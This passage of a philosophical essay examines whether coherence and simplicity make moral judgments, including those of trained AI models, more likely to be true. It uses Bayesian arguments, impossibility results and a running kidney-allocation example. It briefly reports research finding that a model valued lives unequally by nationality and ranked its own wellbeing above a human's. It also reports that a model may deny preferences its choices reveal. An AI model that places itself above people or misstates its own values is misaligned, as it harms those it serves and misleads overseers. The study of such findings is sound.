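where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability, with no gap giving 50%. Like the logistic model of kidney choices, this formula cannot represent a cycle, so it fits well only if the choices come close to a single ranking.

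Fit and completeness both improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how firmly a model preferred one outcome to the other. Cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The rankings partly carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

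The large models could still have given unstable answers to some questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the replies, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. If x and y are nearly tied and both are clearly better than z, the choice between x and y can flip with their order without creating a cycle. A low rate of cycles is therefore compatible with order effects in close comparisons, where a moral adviser would matter most.

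Nor were the values in these rankings obviously good ones. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A ranking that treated all these lives equally would have been no less transitive.

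Larger models' rankings were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is pretraining on overlapping text, but their comparison by size doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Later training can change a ranking. When they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell. Coherence gave no reason to prefer the new ranking to the old one, and the researchers preferred it because of how a citizens' assembly reaches its decisions.

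### Stated principles

According to Mazeika and colleagues, a model whose choices favour the people of one country may deny that preference when asked directly. Its choices can therefore be coherent in the economist's sense and still contradict the principle of equal treatment expressed in its answer.

Giving the model the principle in advance doesn't necessarily make its verdicts consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several leading models had to apply one school of ethics to scenarios that differed only slightly, and their verdicts were still significantly inconsistent. But a small difference can matter to an ethical theory. A utilitarian, for example, should change their verdict if the altered detail changes who benefits, so results like this depend on how carefully the researchers chose the variations.

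Madur asked models to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, then compared their answers with and without a reasoning step. In all five models, reasoning changed the framework more often than the verdict. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on 8% of scenarios and its framework on 19%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 1% and its framework on 9%. Different frameworks often support the same verdict, so a model can change its framework without contradicting itself. But the pattern suggests that the models may be attaching a principle to a verdict they would have given anyway. If so, the stated principle is a poor guide to their verdict on the next case.

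## Does coherence make moral beliefs more likely to be true?

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a moral principle is true or false, for example the principle that a kidney should go to the patient who would gain more years of life. Three people then judge three different cases, and all three verdicts support the principle. Each verdict is 70% reliable, meaning that it had a 70% chance of supporting the principle if the principle is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the verdicts are also independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3:

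odds = 1 × (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

Together, the three verdicts raise the probability to about 93%, while any one of them alone would have raised it only to 70%. If all three people are repeating what the same teacher told them, the second and third verdicts add no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%.

Agreement between independent sources is the strongest reason to think that coherence is truth-conducive, meaning that it makes beliefs more likely to be true. The argument goes back to C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that rather unreliable witnesses can make a story credible by telling it independently, as long as each has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour later claimed that independence was enough, even without that initial credibility. Olsson (2002) proved in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that Lewis was right, provided that "independent" means that each report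 depends directly only on the fact it is about.

The kidney example shows why. A worthless verdict is as likely to support a false principle as a true one, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and a thousand such verdicts leave the odds where they were. If the verdicts are worse than worthless, agreement counts against the principle. Three independent verdicts that are each right 40% of the time lower its probability to 23%. (Huemer, who once made a similar argument against BonJour, now rejects this definition of independence. Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* explains why probability theory leaves room for BonJour's view.)

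### Larger sets and lower probabilities

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the objection with an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they cannot be more probable, because every penguin is a flightless bird and some flightless birds are not penguins.

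This calculation ignores the fact that a witness reported each claim. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, there is a 2% chance that Tweety is a penguin, 1% that it is another flightless bird, 47% that it is a bird that flies, 49% that it is some other animal that doesn't fly and 1% that it is some other animal that does. Each witness is five times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl speak, the probability that both are right is about 13%. After Rick also speaks, the probability that all three are right is about 33%. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson answered Klein and Warfield with an example of this kind. Merricks (1995) replied differently in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*. He accepted that a larger set is more likely to contain a falsehood but denied that coherentists have to assess whole sets instead of the individual beliefs in them.

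### The impossibility results

The objection returned in a stronger form that takes the reports into account. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume independent sources that are all equally reliable, and define reliability as

r = 1 − P(report if false) / P(report if true)

so that r is 0 for a useless source and 1 for a perfect one. If sources report n claims, the probability that all of the claims are true is then

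P(all true given the reports) = a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ]

where aᵢ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true, before the reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
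| All three true, after reports with r = 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All three true, after reports with r = 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

When the sources are good (r = 0.9), the main risk is that one of them has made a mistake. This is more likely in set 1, so set 2 is more probable. When the sources are poor (r = 0.5), two mistakes are also a serious possibility, which makes set 2 less probable than set 1. Coherence is supposed to depend on how the claims fit together and not on who reported them, so a coherence ranking of the two sets can't change with the sources' reliability. Whichever set is ranked as more coherent will therefore be less probable at one of the two levels.

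In *Against Coherence* (2005), Olsson proved a similar result about two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Some measures of coherence score certain agreeing pairs of reports higher than others, for example when the claim is more specific. For any such measure, there is some probability of the witnesses being reliable at which the more coherent pair is less likely to be true.

Both proofs assume that the sources are independent and that each has some credibility. These assumptions favour the coherentist, but the proofs show that even then coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth.

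### Replies to the results

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, offer five ways to avoid the impossibility result. One is to count two sets as equally coherent whenever which one is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. A more coherent set would then still always be more probable. They also accept that coherence doesn't distinguish between cases in which two witnesses agree completely. But coherence then gives no guidance in the cases where someone most needs it.

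Meijs and Douven also suggest that a fair comparison should hold fixed the probability of each claim taken separately, whereas Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the probability that all the claims are true. Under Meijs and Douven's rule, the coherentist can treat a higher joint probability as the effect of coherence. The table contains no counterexample under this rule, because the average probability of the claims before the reports is 28% in set 1 and 42% in set 2. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample that satisfied their rule, but they had no proof that none exists.

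According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Wheeler mainly objects to the definition of independence used in these results, and suggests asking whether coherence indicates that the sources are reliable rather than that their claims are true. This seems closer to how people use coherence with witnesses, since a detective who hears three matching stories comes to trust the people who told them. But Stefan Schubert has proved that, in general, no measure of coherence reliably indicates the reliability of sources either.

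More coherent sets of beliefs still tend to be more probable. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost every established measure of coherence gave the more probable set the higher score in most cases. Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* argues that coherence always implies some increase in the probability of truth, though it may be small. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and concludes that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is missing.

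Even if coherence tends to make beliefs more likely to be true, that tendency may be hard to use on a whole moral outlook. One popular principle calls a set of claims coherent if they are all positively correlated, and incoherent if they are all negatively correlated. When Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions for each set size, the principle applied to 2,400 sets of three claims, 227 of four, nine of five and none of six. In larger sets, some claims support each other while others count against each other, and it is unclear how to combine these relations into an overall judgment of coherence. Sixty kidney verdicts from a single session make a far larger set than those whose coherence people can clearly judge by intuition.

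### Garbage in, garbage out

Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, observes that modern moral philosophers revere coherence, often without saying so. In 1979, Richard Brandt objected that a set of moral beliefs could be more coherent than all its rivals and still be a fiction if none of the beliefs had any credibility to begin with, which is Lewis's condition applied to ethics.

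Peter Singer gave reasons to think that moral verdicts fail the condition. He thought many of them probably come from religions that people have since abandoned, from warped attitudes to sex, or from customs that once helped a group survive. Adjusting such verdicts until they fit together produces a tidier version of the same prejudices. This "garbage in, garbage out" objection also applied to the simulations of reflective equilibrium.

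Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person is calm, confident and impartial, has nothing to gain from the judgment, and applies the method of reflective equilibrium without a mistake. The judgment survives but is still absurd, and Kelly and McGrath deny that the person is reasonable to hold it. A defender could require people to start only from judgments they are already justified in holding, but then the important work of determining which judgments are justified happens before the method begins.

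Sharon Street discusses a still more extreme figure, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else and knows all the relevant facts and reasons perfectly. Some characters with eccentric values are bound to be incoherent somewhere. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes Street's point about a man who doesn't care about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. If he starts to care at midnight, his earlier self schedules an agonising operation that his later self bitterly regrets. Caligula needn't have any conflict of this sort.

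Realists and constructivists draw different conclusions from the example. To a realist, Caligula clearly shows that perfectly coherent values can be completely wrong. Street, a constructivist, holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, and so accepts that Caligula has reason to torture. On this view, he has not missed any moral truth. Many people will think this conclusion is unacceptable, even if it preserves the link between coherence and correctness. The view also offers little reassurance to a developer, who presumably wants a model to do more than bring consistency to whatever values are in its training data.

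### Three replies

The most direct reply is that considered judgments do have some initial credibility. If they are even slightly more reliable than chance, coherence among them can add to that credibility. Thirty independent verdicts that are each right 51% of the time would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to about 77% if they all supported it. Critics answer that nobody can explain how people detect moral facts in the way we can explain how eyes detect light. Norman Daniels thought it premature to demand such an explanation, because people relied on their eyes long before they had a theory of vision.

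That may excuse the missing explanation, but it doesn't show that moral verdicts are credible. There is some evidence about how credible they can be on hard cases. If one of the two patients in the evenly split kidney case had the better claim, either 52.9% or 47.1% of the verdicts on that case were right. Both figures are well below 70%, whatever caused the split. Verdicts on the easy cases, with about 99% agreement, could be much more reliable, but those are the cases where people least need correction.

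A second reply appeals to the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium, which help when they rest on independent evidence. If psychologists showed that people rate obese patients lower even when surgery is no riskier for them, someone who had cited surgical risk would have a reason to doubt their own verdict. Consistency alone could not supply that reason. But a culture that shares a prejudice often has theories that support it. And Caligula can accept every true theory in psychology and biology without any pressure to stop torturing people.

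Other philosophers defend coherence without treating it as evidence of truth. Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, questions the assumption that cognitive success consists in knowing individual propositions. One alternative is to value understanding, which involves seeing how a person's many commitments bear on each other. For Rawls, to justify a principle to someone is to argue from premises that both sides accept, and such an argument needs a coherent set of shared judgments. Joe Carlsmith asks what reason a person has to systematise their intuitions if there is no objective moral truth. Understanding and justification to others are two possible answers. Both are benefits, but neither supports the claim that a model's settled answers are nearer the truth, since people can understand a false theory well and can justify a prejudice to everyone who shares it.

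### Are moral verdicts independent?

People's verdicts can agree and still be independent by Olsson's definition, since people who notice the same fact will tend to agree about it. The verdicts are no longer independent when something other than the fact pushes them in the same direction. Olsson adds that a slight influence of one report on another weakens the effect of coherence without destroying it. It is easy to underestimate how much the effect weakens.

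Suppose again that each verdict is 70% reliable, but there is a 10% chance that everyone is following a single source, which is also 70% reliable. The table shows the probability that the principle is true when all the verdicts support it, starting from even odds.

| Unanimous verdicts | Certainly independent | 10% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |
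| 10 | over 99% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99% | 70% |

After four verdicts agree, each additional one that agrees makes the principle less probable. Ten independent people who are each right 70% of the time would all support a true principle less than 3% of the time, so if they do all support it, they probably share a source. Unanimous agreement among many people is then hardly better evidence than one person's verdict.

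People's moral verdicts share many sources. Those who grew up in the same society learned from the same religions, laws, schools and stories. Framing effects push many people's verdicts in the same direction, as a shared dislike of obese patients would. A model's training data can come from an even narrower group, as Delphi's did, mostly from educated white Americans. Verdicts from people in societies that have had little contact with each other would be better evidence, as would verdicts that go against the interests of the people who give them. But even these people share an evolutionary history, which could have given them the same biases.

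Nobody can directly measure how often people share moral errors. Researchers can count how often two annotators make the same mistake on mathematics problems because they have the correct answers. They have no such answers for moral cases, so when two people agree, the data don't show whether both are right or both have made the same error.

A single person's verdicts may also cohere because that person already accepts the years principle and applies it to each new case, so that sixty verdicts are one opinion stated sixty times. In his 1951 paper, Rawls guarded against this by excluding judgments that people reach by consciously applying a principle. Reflective equilibrium reintroduces the problem because people using it revise their verdicts to fit their principles. In a passage that Olsson quotes, Lewis called it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "fudged their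 stories into agreement". Any evidence from coherence therefore comes from how well the verdicts fitted together before anyone adjusted them.

A trained model's answers all come from one set of parameters, so their agreement with one another would be unsurprising even if they were false. Internal Coherence Maximization goes further by searching for labels that can be predicted from one another, so the search itself produces their coherence. Coherence can support a model's answers only if it comes from patterns in the original verdicts, and only to the extent that the people who gave those verdicts were credible and independent.

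### What an inconsistency shows

Even without any of these assumptions, inconsistency shows that at least one belief is false. Suppose a person believes that Sam deserves blame for being timid, that Sam could not have chosen to be otherwise, and that nobody deserves blame for a trait they could not have chosen. At most two of these claims can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. If the person is 90% confident in each, the probabilities add up to 2.7 and must fall by at least 0.7 in total to be consistent. This is true even if the person learned all three beliefs from the same bad teacher.

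The arithmetic doesn't determine how the person should divide their confidence among the claims. They could drop the blame, as Rawls thought people often do, but they would be just as consistent if they decided that Sam could have chosen differently. To choose between these, they need information about the individual claims that shows which is least credible. Counting each claim's supporters is not a safe substitute, because if a common prejudice leads most people to blame the timid, the mistaken claim will also be the popular one.

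A person with an inconsistent set of beliefs doesn't seem to be unjustified in holding every one of them, as Roche observes in *Coherentism and inconsistency*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes a contrary view, on which incoherent beliefs are never justified. But any large set of beliefs is likely to contain errors. If each of sixty moral judgments independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all sixty are right is about 5%.

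A model that fits most of its training verdicts with a compact rule therefore gives a developer a modest but sound way to find cases to review. Where the rule and a label conflict, at least one of them is wrong, so the case is worth reviewing by someone who can consider the reasons on each side.

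## Is a simpler moral theory more likely to be true?

Suppose a short rule fits 17 of a person's 20 verdicts. Its shortness could be a reason to treat the other three as mistakes, or a sign that the rule leaves something out. Someone reviewing the three verdicts has to decide how much weight to give the rule's shortness.

### Ethics as curve fitting

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares reflective equilibrium to drawing a curve through scattered points on a graph. A wavy enough curve passes through every point. A straight line misses most of them, and whoever draws it has to put the misses down to error. In ethics, the points are verdicts on particular cases and the curve is a set of principles. To choose between curves, a person also needs a model of error, which describes how verdicts tend to stray from the moral truth, and a prior, which describes how plausible each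 set of principles was before anyone looked at the verdicts. The best set of principles has the highest value of

prior × likelihood

where the likelihood is the probability of getting the actual verdicts if those principles and that model of error are correct.

Hanson holds that the more error people expect in their moral judgments, the simpler the principles they should prefer. The same applies to fitting a curve to data, where larger errors make an apparent bend less likely to be real. In the earlier calculation, an exception to a principle similarly needed more judgments in its favour when judgments were wrong more often.

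People with the same verdicts can therefore reach different equilibria. Someone who strongly favours a principle from the start, and expects the verdicts to contain large errors in the same direction, may keep that principle whatever the verdicts are. Someone who expects few errors and has no preference for simplicity will keep nearly every verdict.

Hanson's main subject is health care, so the argument applies directly to the kidney cases. Hanson suggests that people's moral feelings about medicine evolved partly to show loyalty to allies, and that people are unaware of this. Philosophers commonly distrust a moral feeling if it arose by historical accident or reflects a hidden bias towards a person's own group, and Hanson thinks that feelings about medicine are suspect for both reasons. Hanson proposes fitting principles mainly to verdicts from other areas of life and then applying them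 to medicine. This might, but need not, lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, Hanson says. The evolutionary story is speculative, but any good evidence that one group of verdicts is unreliable would justify the same treatment.

### A Bayesian argument

Hanson's method gives no reason why simple principles should have any advantage. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* offers one that works even if the prior is neutral. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably wrote them together, because two people working separately would almost never produce the same text. Zhao argues that a single explanation of many moral facts has the same kind of advantage over many separate explanations.

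Take ten kinds of act that seem wrong, such as injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. One theory says that a separate duty covers each kind and that nothing connects the duties. As far as this theory goes, each kind of act could have been either wrong or permissible, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of moral fact. A rival theory says that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If there are 20 candidate features, this theory allows only 20 patterns. Suppose that one of them is the actual pattern, and that each theory treats all the patterns it allows as equally likely:

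P(actual pattern given separate duties) = 1/1,024

P(actual pattern given a single feature) = 1/20

The facts are about 51 times as probable under the single-feature theory as under the theory of separate duties. In general, with n duties and m candidate features, the ratio is 2ⁿ/m. If the two theories were equally plausible beforehand, the single-feature theory is now about 98% likely to be true. To reject it, someone would have to start out thinking that separate duties were more than 51 times as plausible as a single feature.

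This result depends heavily on the assumption that the patterns are equally likely. Someone who believes in separate duties may deny that injuring people could just as easily have been permissible. If each of the ten kinds of act had an independent 90% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even a single-feature theory that guaranteed this pattern would then have an advantage of less than three to one.

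The calculation also treats the moral facts as known, when people have only fallible verdicts about them. Zhao therefore makes the comparison depend on how much a person trusts those verdicts and how complex they expected morality to be. To see the effect of both, suppose there are verdicts on 20 kinds of act and 20 candidate features. The best feature agrees with 17 of the verdicts, and each of the others agrees with ten. If each verdict independently has a chance e of being wrong, then

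P(verdicts given a single feature) = (1/20) × [(1 − e)¹⁷e³ + 19(1 − e)¹⁰e¹⁰]

Under separate duties, all sets of verdicts are equally likely, so each has probability 1/2²⁰ whatever the value of e. The table shows how probable the single-feature theory is given the verdicts, assuming that one of the two theories is true.

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Theories equally plausible beforehand | Separate duties ten times as plausible beforehand |
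|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | under 1% |
| 5% | 73% | 22% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 20% | 90% | 49% |
| 30% | 78% | 26% |
| 40% | 55% | 11% |

If verdicts are almost never wrong, three that don't fit the simple theory are enough to make it improbable. If 10% or 20% of verdicts are wrong, three misfits out of 20 are roughly what we would expect. At higher error rates, the verdicts are weaker evidence about either theory, and the probabilities move back towards the priors. Expecting more error therefore helps the simple theory only up to a point, unless the prior already favours simplicity, as Hanson says priors usually do.

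The table also assumes that errors are independent. If most people share a prejudice, the calculation could favour the feature they are prejudiced about.

### Why anti-realists can't use the argument

Zhao's argument is about which theory is more likely to match the moral facts, so only moral realists, who think there are such facts, can use it. Zhao counts people as realists even if they believe that moral truths depend on human minds, which would include some constructivists. Realists who think that moral facts are part of the natural world tend to expect them to be simple, while those who think that morality is separate from nature have less reason to.

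Zhao considers three other reasons for wanting a simple theory:

- **Convenience.** A simple theory might be easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgments without effort, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of many possible acts. Convenience also provides no exchange rate between simplicity and fit, whereas a realist can measure both by their effect on the probability of truth.
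- **Fairness.** Shelly Kagan rejects moral distinctions that no more general distinction explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction between people of different skin colours. Zhao replies that most people accept some distinctions of this kind, including the one between friends and strangers, and that every theory has to stop at one somewhere.
- **Taste.** Jonathan Bennett wanted general principles as a matter of personal preference. Zhao objects that moral judgments tell other people what to do, and compares this to insisting on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park.

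Quasi-realists are anti-realists who think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval but still want to talk of moral truth. They could try to restate the argument in terms of how confident people are in moral claims. Zhao doubts that this works, because the strength of disapproval seems to correspond to how wrong an act is, not to how sure someone is that it is wrong. Even if attitudes come with something like confidence, it isn't clear why that should follow the rules of probability.

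If Zhao is right, an anti-realist can still revise a few moral judgments for the sake of simplicity but has no good reason to overturn many of them. A developer might want a compact moral model because it is easier to inspect, but that is no reason to believe its verdicts.

### Moral overfitting

A model overfits when it follows accidents in its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers routinely risk this and have no accepted method for avoiding it. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which help make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict whether acts are right or wrong. A law can't have exceptions, but a model can be wrong about some cases and still be useful, as many models in biology are.

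One of Powers's examples comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle does not distinguish between men and women, so it seems to condemn marriages in which husbands rule their wives. Kant nevertheless defended the husband's superiority, and people around him saw nothing wrong with such marriages. Powers describes Kant's defense as adding a parameter to a good model to make it fit bad data, but does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

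Powers objects that the new parameter in such a model is ad hoc, and that the model's fit shows very little because adding parameters like this can make a model fit any verdict. Powers also argues that the model makes bad predictions, since it would imply that unequal incomes and unequal roles in public life are acceptable too. The last objection is that a model adjusted to fit every verdict can't help anyone notice that some of the verdicts are wrong.

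Adding a parameter to fit Kant's prejudice is probably not overfitting in the statistical sense. A statistician would test the parameter on verdicts that the modeller had not used. If those verdicts came from Kant's neighbours, who shared the prejudice, the parameter would have passed. A penalty for complexity would not have excluded it either, because the neighbours could have supplied thousands of verdicts that supported it.

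Powers's diagnosis seems to fit the debate about trolley cases better. There, a philosopher proposes a principle, someone invents a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and the philosopher revises the principle to cover that case. The index of one book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem". If even a few of the verdicts on such cases are mistaken, principles that fit all the verdicts reproduce those mistakes.

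The checks that scientists use against overfitting are hard to apply to moral theories. Scientists can test a finished model on data they held back, but Powers points out that nobody knows which moral verdicts to hold back, or whether there are enough good ones to do so. Scientists can also check whether other models give the same results. Moral models mostly give the same verdicts on easy cases such as breaking promises, but they give different verdicts on harming one person to save many, where people want help. Powers would use simplicity only to choose between models that are equally good in every other respect.

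The underlying problem is that we have no set of correct moral answers to check a model against. A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but Powers sets aside the question of whether or how anyone could compare a moral model's predictions with the moral facts.

Published moral intuitions may not be a fair sample of people's intuitions either. *An ad-hominem attack on anti-consequentialism*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, argues that philosophers with simple moral views have less to write about, so the literature favours complicated theories, and that no experiments exist to correct this. If so, the published intuitions would make morality look more complicated than it is.

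Powers's remedy is for modellers to give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates the standard trolley cases. It doesn't obviously generate Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is also heading for the five people, and the diverted trolley hits someone whose body stops the tractor. If a model gives a strange answer there, Powers suggests it may be better to leave the case out than to change the model. Powers grants that this is only a recommendation and that some odd cases may matter for other reasons. The remedy wouldn't have helped with Kant, because unequal marriages were ordinary cases that a very simple rule could generate.

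### The case for complexity

Perhaps the moral truth is complicated, and simple theories are simple only because they ignore part of it. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic" (quoted by Zhao). He recognised several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not injuring people, with no deeper principle behind them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it can give way to a weightier one. Ross thought that a mature person who considers these duties carefully can see that they are genuine, much as one sees that a mathematical axiom is true. Someone this confident belongs in the top row of the table, where three misfits nearly rule out the simple theory.

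In *Moral Theory*, Portmore (2023) denies that simplicity is a virtue of explanations, and recognizes only modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. Portmore treats people's intuitions as the data for a moral theory, holds that people may trust their intuitions until they have grounds for doubt, and warns against underfitting as well as overfitting the data. Zhao's argument may survive this objection, because it favors the single-feature theory for ruling out more patterns in advance. That looks like predictive power, and a longer theory that ruled out just as many patterns would have the same advantage.

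Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further than Ross and doubt that morality depends on principles. They think a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, a long wait usually strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, but perhaps not if the patient waited because they kept turning down suitable kidneys. Someone who believes in principles can add a clause about refusals, but a particularist expects that new cases will always require more clauses, so no finite list will be complete.

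If there are no such principles, it is hard to see how people learn to judge new cases. Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain this, since they can learn to classify from examples without anyone giving them a rule. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini trained small networks to classify moral cases and used them to question this suggestion. Guarini's argument relies on surveyable standards, which are limited in length and complexity. Such a standard might specify only that a feature counts for or against an act, without settling the verdict. Guarini treats these standards as attempts to describe how cases resemble each other.

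The doubt seems justified, because a network can learn a compact rule that nobody gave it, as Liu and Lu's networks did with addition. A network's success at classifying moral cases therefore isn't evidence that no short rule covers them.

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, offer a way to keep simple principles without overruling many verdicts. They suggest that some moral principles are generics, like "snakes are venomous", which is true even though only about 15% of snake species are. If "lying is wrong" is a generic, it doesn't conflict with the verdict that someone may lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, whereas "lying is always wrong" does.

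They also argue that people sometimes accept a false universal claim because the matching generic is true. In one experiment, researchers showed four-year-olds a picture of eight imaginary animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. The children agreed in 51% of trials that all gorps have curly hair, but in only 21% that all of *these* gorps do. Adults in the same study did not make this mistake. Lerner and Leslie think that adults might make it under more demanding conditions, and that the effect extends to moral principles. If so, a sweeping moral principle can seem obviously true when it is false.

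Treating principles as generics removes contradictions but makes the principles less informative. A generic can be true even if most cases are exceptions, and it needn't specify which ones. A learner that minimises description length would save few bits by adopting a generic, because it would still have to record most of the exceptions separately.

Lerner and Leslie also recommend choosing the principle that fits more verdicts, unless there is independent reason to doubt the verdicts that don't fit. This is very close to the practice Powers criticises. The disagreement is about whether expecting some verdicts to be wrong is reason enough to leave some out when nobody can say which ones are wrong.

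### A middle view

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) argues that people know moral truths by intuition but that many intuitions are wrong. Huemer recommends giving less weight to intuitions that a known bias would explain, such as those that flatter a person's society, serve the person's interests or favour behaviour that would have helped their ancestors to reproduce. Learning that an intuition has such a source doesn't show that it is false, but it removes the reason to rely on it. Huemer would reject most of conventional sexual morality on these grounds.

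Coherence can then help identify the correct intuitions. Huemer imagines six witnesses to a robbery, two of whom report the same licence number while the other four report four different ones. A detective should trust the two who agree, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. The chance that two of six witnesses would guess the same wrong number is about one in 145 million. Agreement on a single moral verdict is less informative, because at least three of any six yes-or-no answers must match. Huemer's argument therefore requires a large set of intuitions that support each other. Like Lewis's argument about witnesses, it also requires them to be formed independently.

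Huemer sees weaknesses in both verdicts on cases and general principles. Emotion and upbringing distort verdicts on cases more than they distort general principles, but people tend to judge a general principle by typical examples and overlook the exceptions. Mid-level principles, such as "adultery is wrong", suffer from both problems. Huemer has most confidence in formal principles, which constrain moral theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad.

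One such principle is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. Suppose that one act costs Ann one unit of well-being and gives Ben two, while another costs Ben one and gives Ann two. Many people believe that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they benefit someone else slightly more. If both acts harm people in such a way, each is wrong, and the principle implies that doing both is wrong. Yet doing both would leave Ann and Ben each one unit better off, which seems permissible. These judgments conflict, and Huemer thinks the common belief about harm may be the mistaken one, though he acknowledges that its defenders have several possible replies.

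None of this depends on preferring simple theories. According to Bradley's *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories* (2018), Huemer argued in 2009 that scientists' reasons for preferring simpler theories don't apply in philosophy. Bradley thinks they do.

### Simple in which language?

How simple a theory looks depends on the words available for stating it. "Maximise well-being" is short, but Justice Everywhere's *An ad-hominem attack on an ad-hominem attack on non-consequentialism* points out that it leaves many questions open, including whether animals and future people count. The post adds that "live virtuously" is as simple as any principle.

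There is a mathematical limit to how much the choice of language can matter. If languages A and B can both express any computation, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data x in each satisfy

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the length of the programs that translate between the languages, not on x. With enough data, c makes little difference to the total. But in the kidney example, the exception for donors failed by half a bit, and c could easily be hundreds of bits. A few hundred verdicts are far too few to make the choice of language irrelevant.

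Suppose a language has no word for the years a patient would gain, but has one for "adjusted years", which count each year as half if the patient is obese. The prejudiced rule is then short, because it only has to say "choose the patient with more adjusted years". The rule that ignores weight is longer, because it has to double the figure for obese patients before comparing. In ordinary English, the prejudiced rule is the longer one. Each rule gives the same verdicts in both languages, so preferring the shorter rule favours whichever one the language makes easier to state.

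Zhao's argument has the same weakness, because it depends on a short list of candidate features. If any grouping of the ten kinds of act could count as a feature, there would be 1,024 candidates instead of 20, and the single-feature theory would lose its advantage. A realist can reply that only some groupings are genuine moral features, and may be right, but identifying those groupings already requires a good deal of moral knowledge.

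Philosophers of science have raised similar doubts about simplicity in general. Zhao builds on the work of Elliott Sober, who at first defended a single notion of simplicity for all of science. According to Velasco's review of Sober's *Ockham's Razors*, Sober had argued against that view by 1988. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* argues that when scientists appeal to simplicity, their actual justification comes from background facts about the subject. In ethics, people disagree about what those facts are.

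A network's tendency to learn simple functions doesn't settle which language is right for measuring simplicity. For Zhao, a theory is simple if it has few basic principles and uses few basic moral concepts, but a network has no list of either. Which functions are simple for a network depends on how developers build it, how they encode the cases and what it has already learned. A rule that is short in English may not be simple for a network. For example, Wen and colleagues' method never found their rule about poems that mention the sun.

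A language model also learns the vocabulary of the people who wrote its training text. Those people coined convenient words for many of their prejudices, such as "illegitimate" for a child whose parents were not married. If a model more easily learns rules that common words can express, it could easily learn such a prejudice. Developers can partly test for this by describing the same cases in different terms and retraining the model. Any verdicts that change depend on the vocabulary and not just on the judgments that people supplied.

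## Should a coherent model treat the trolley and footbridge cases alike?

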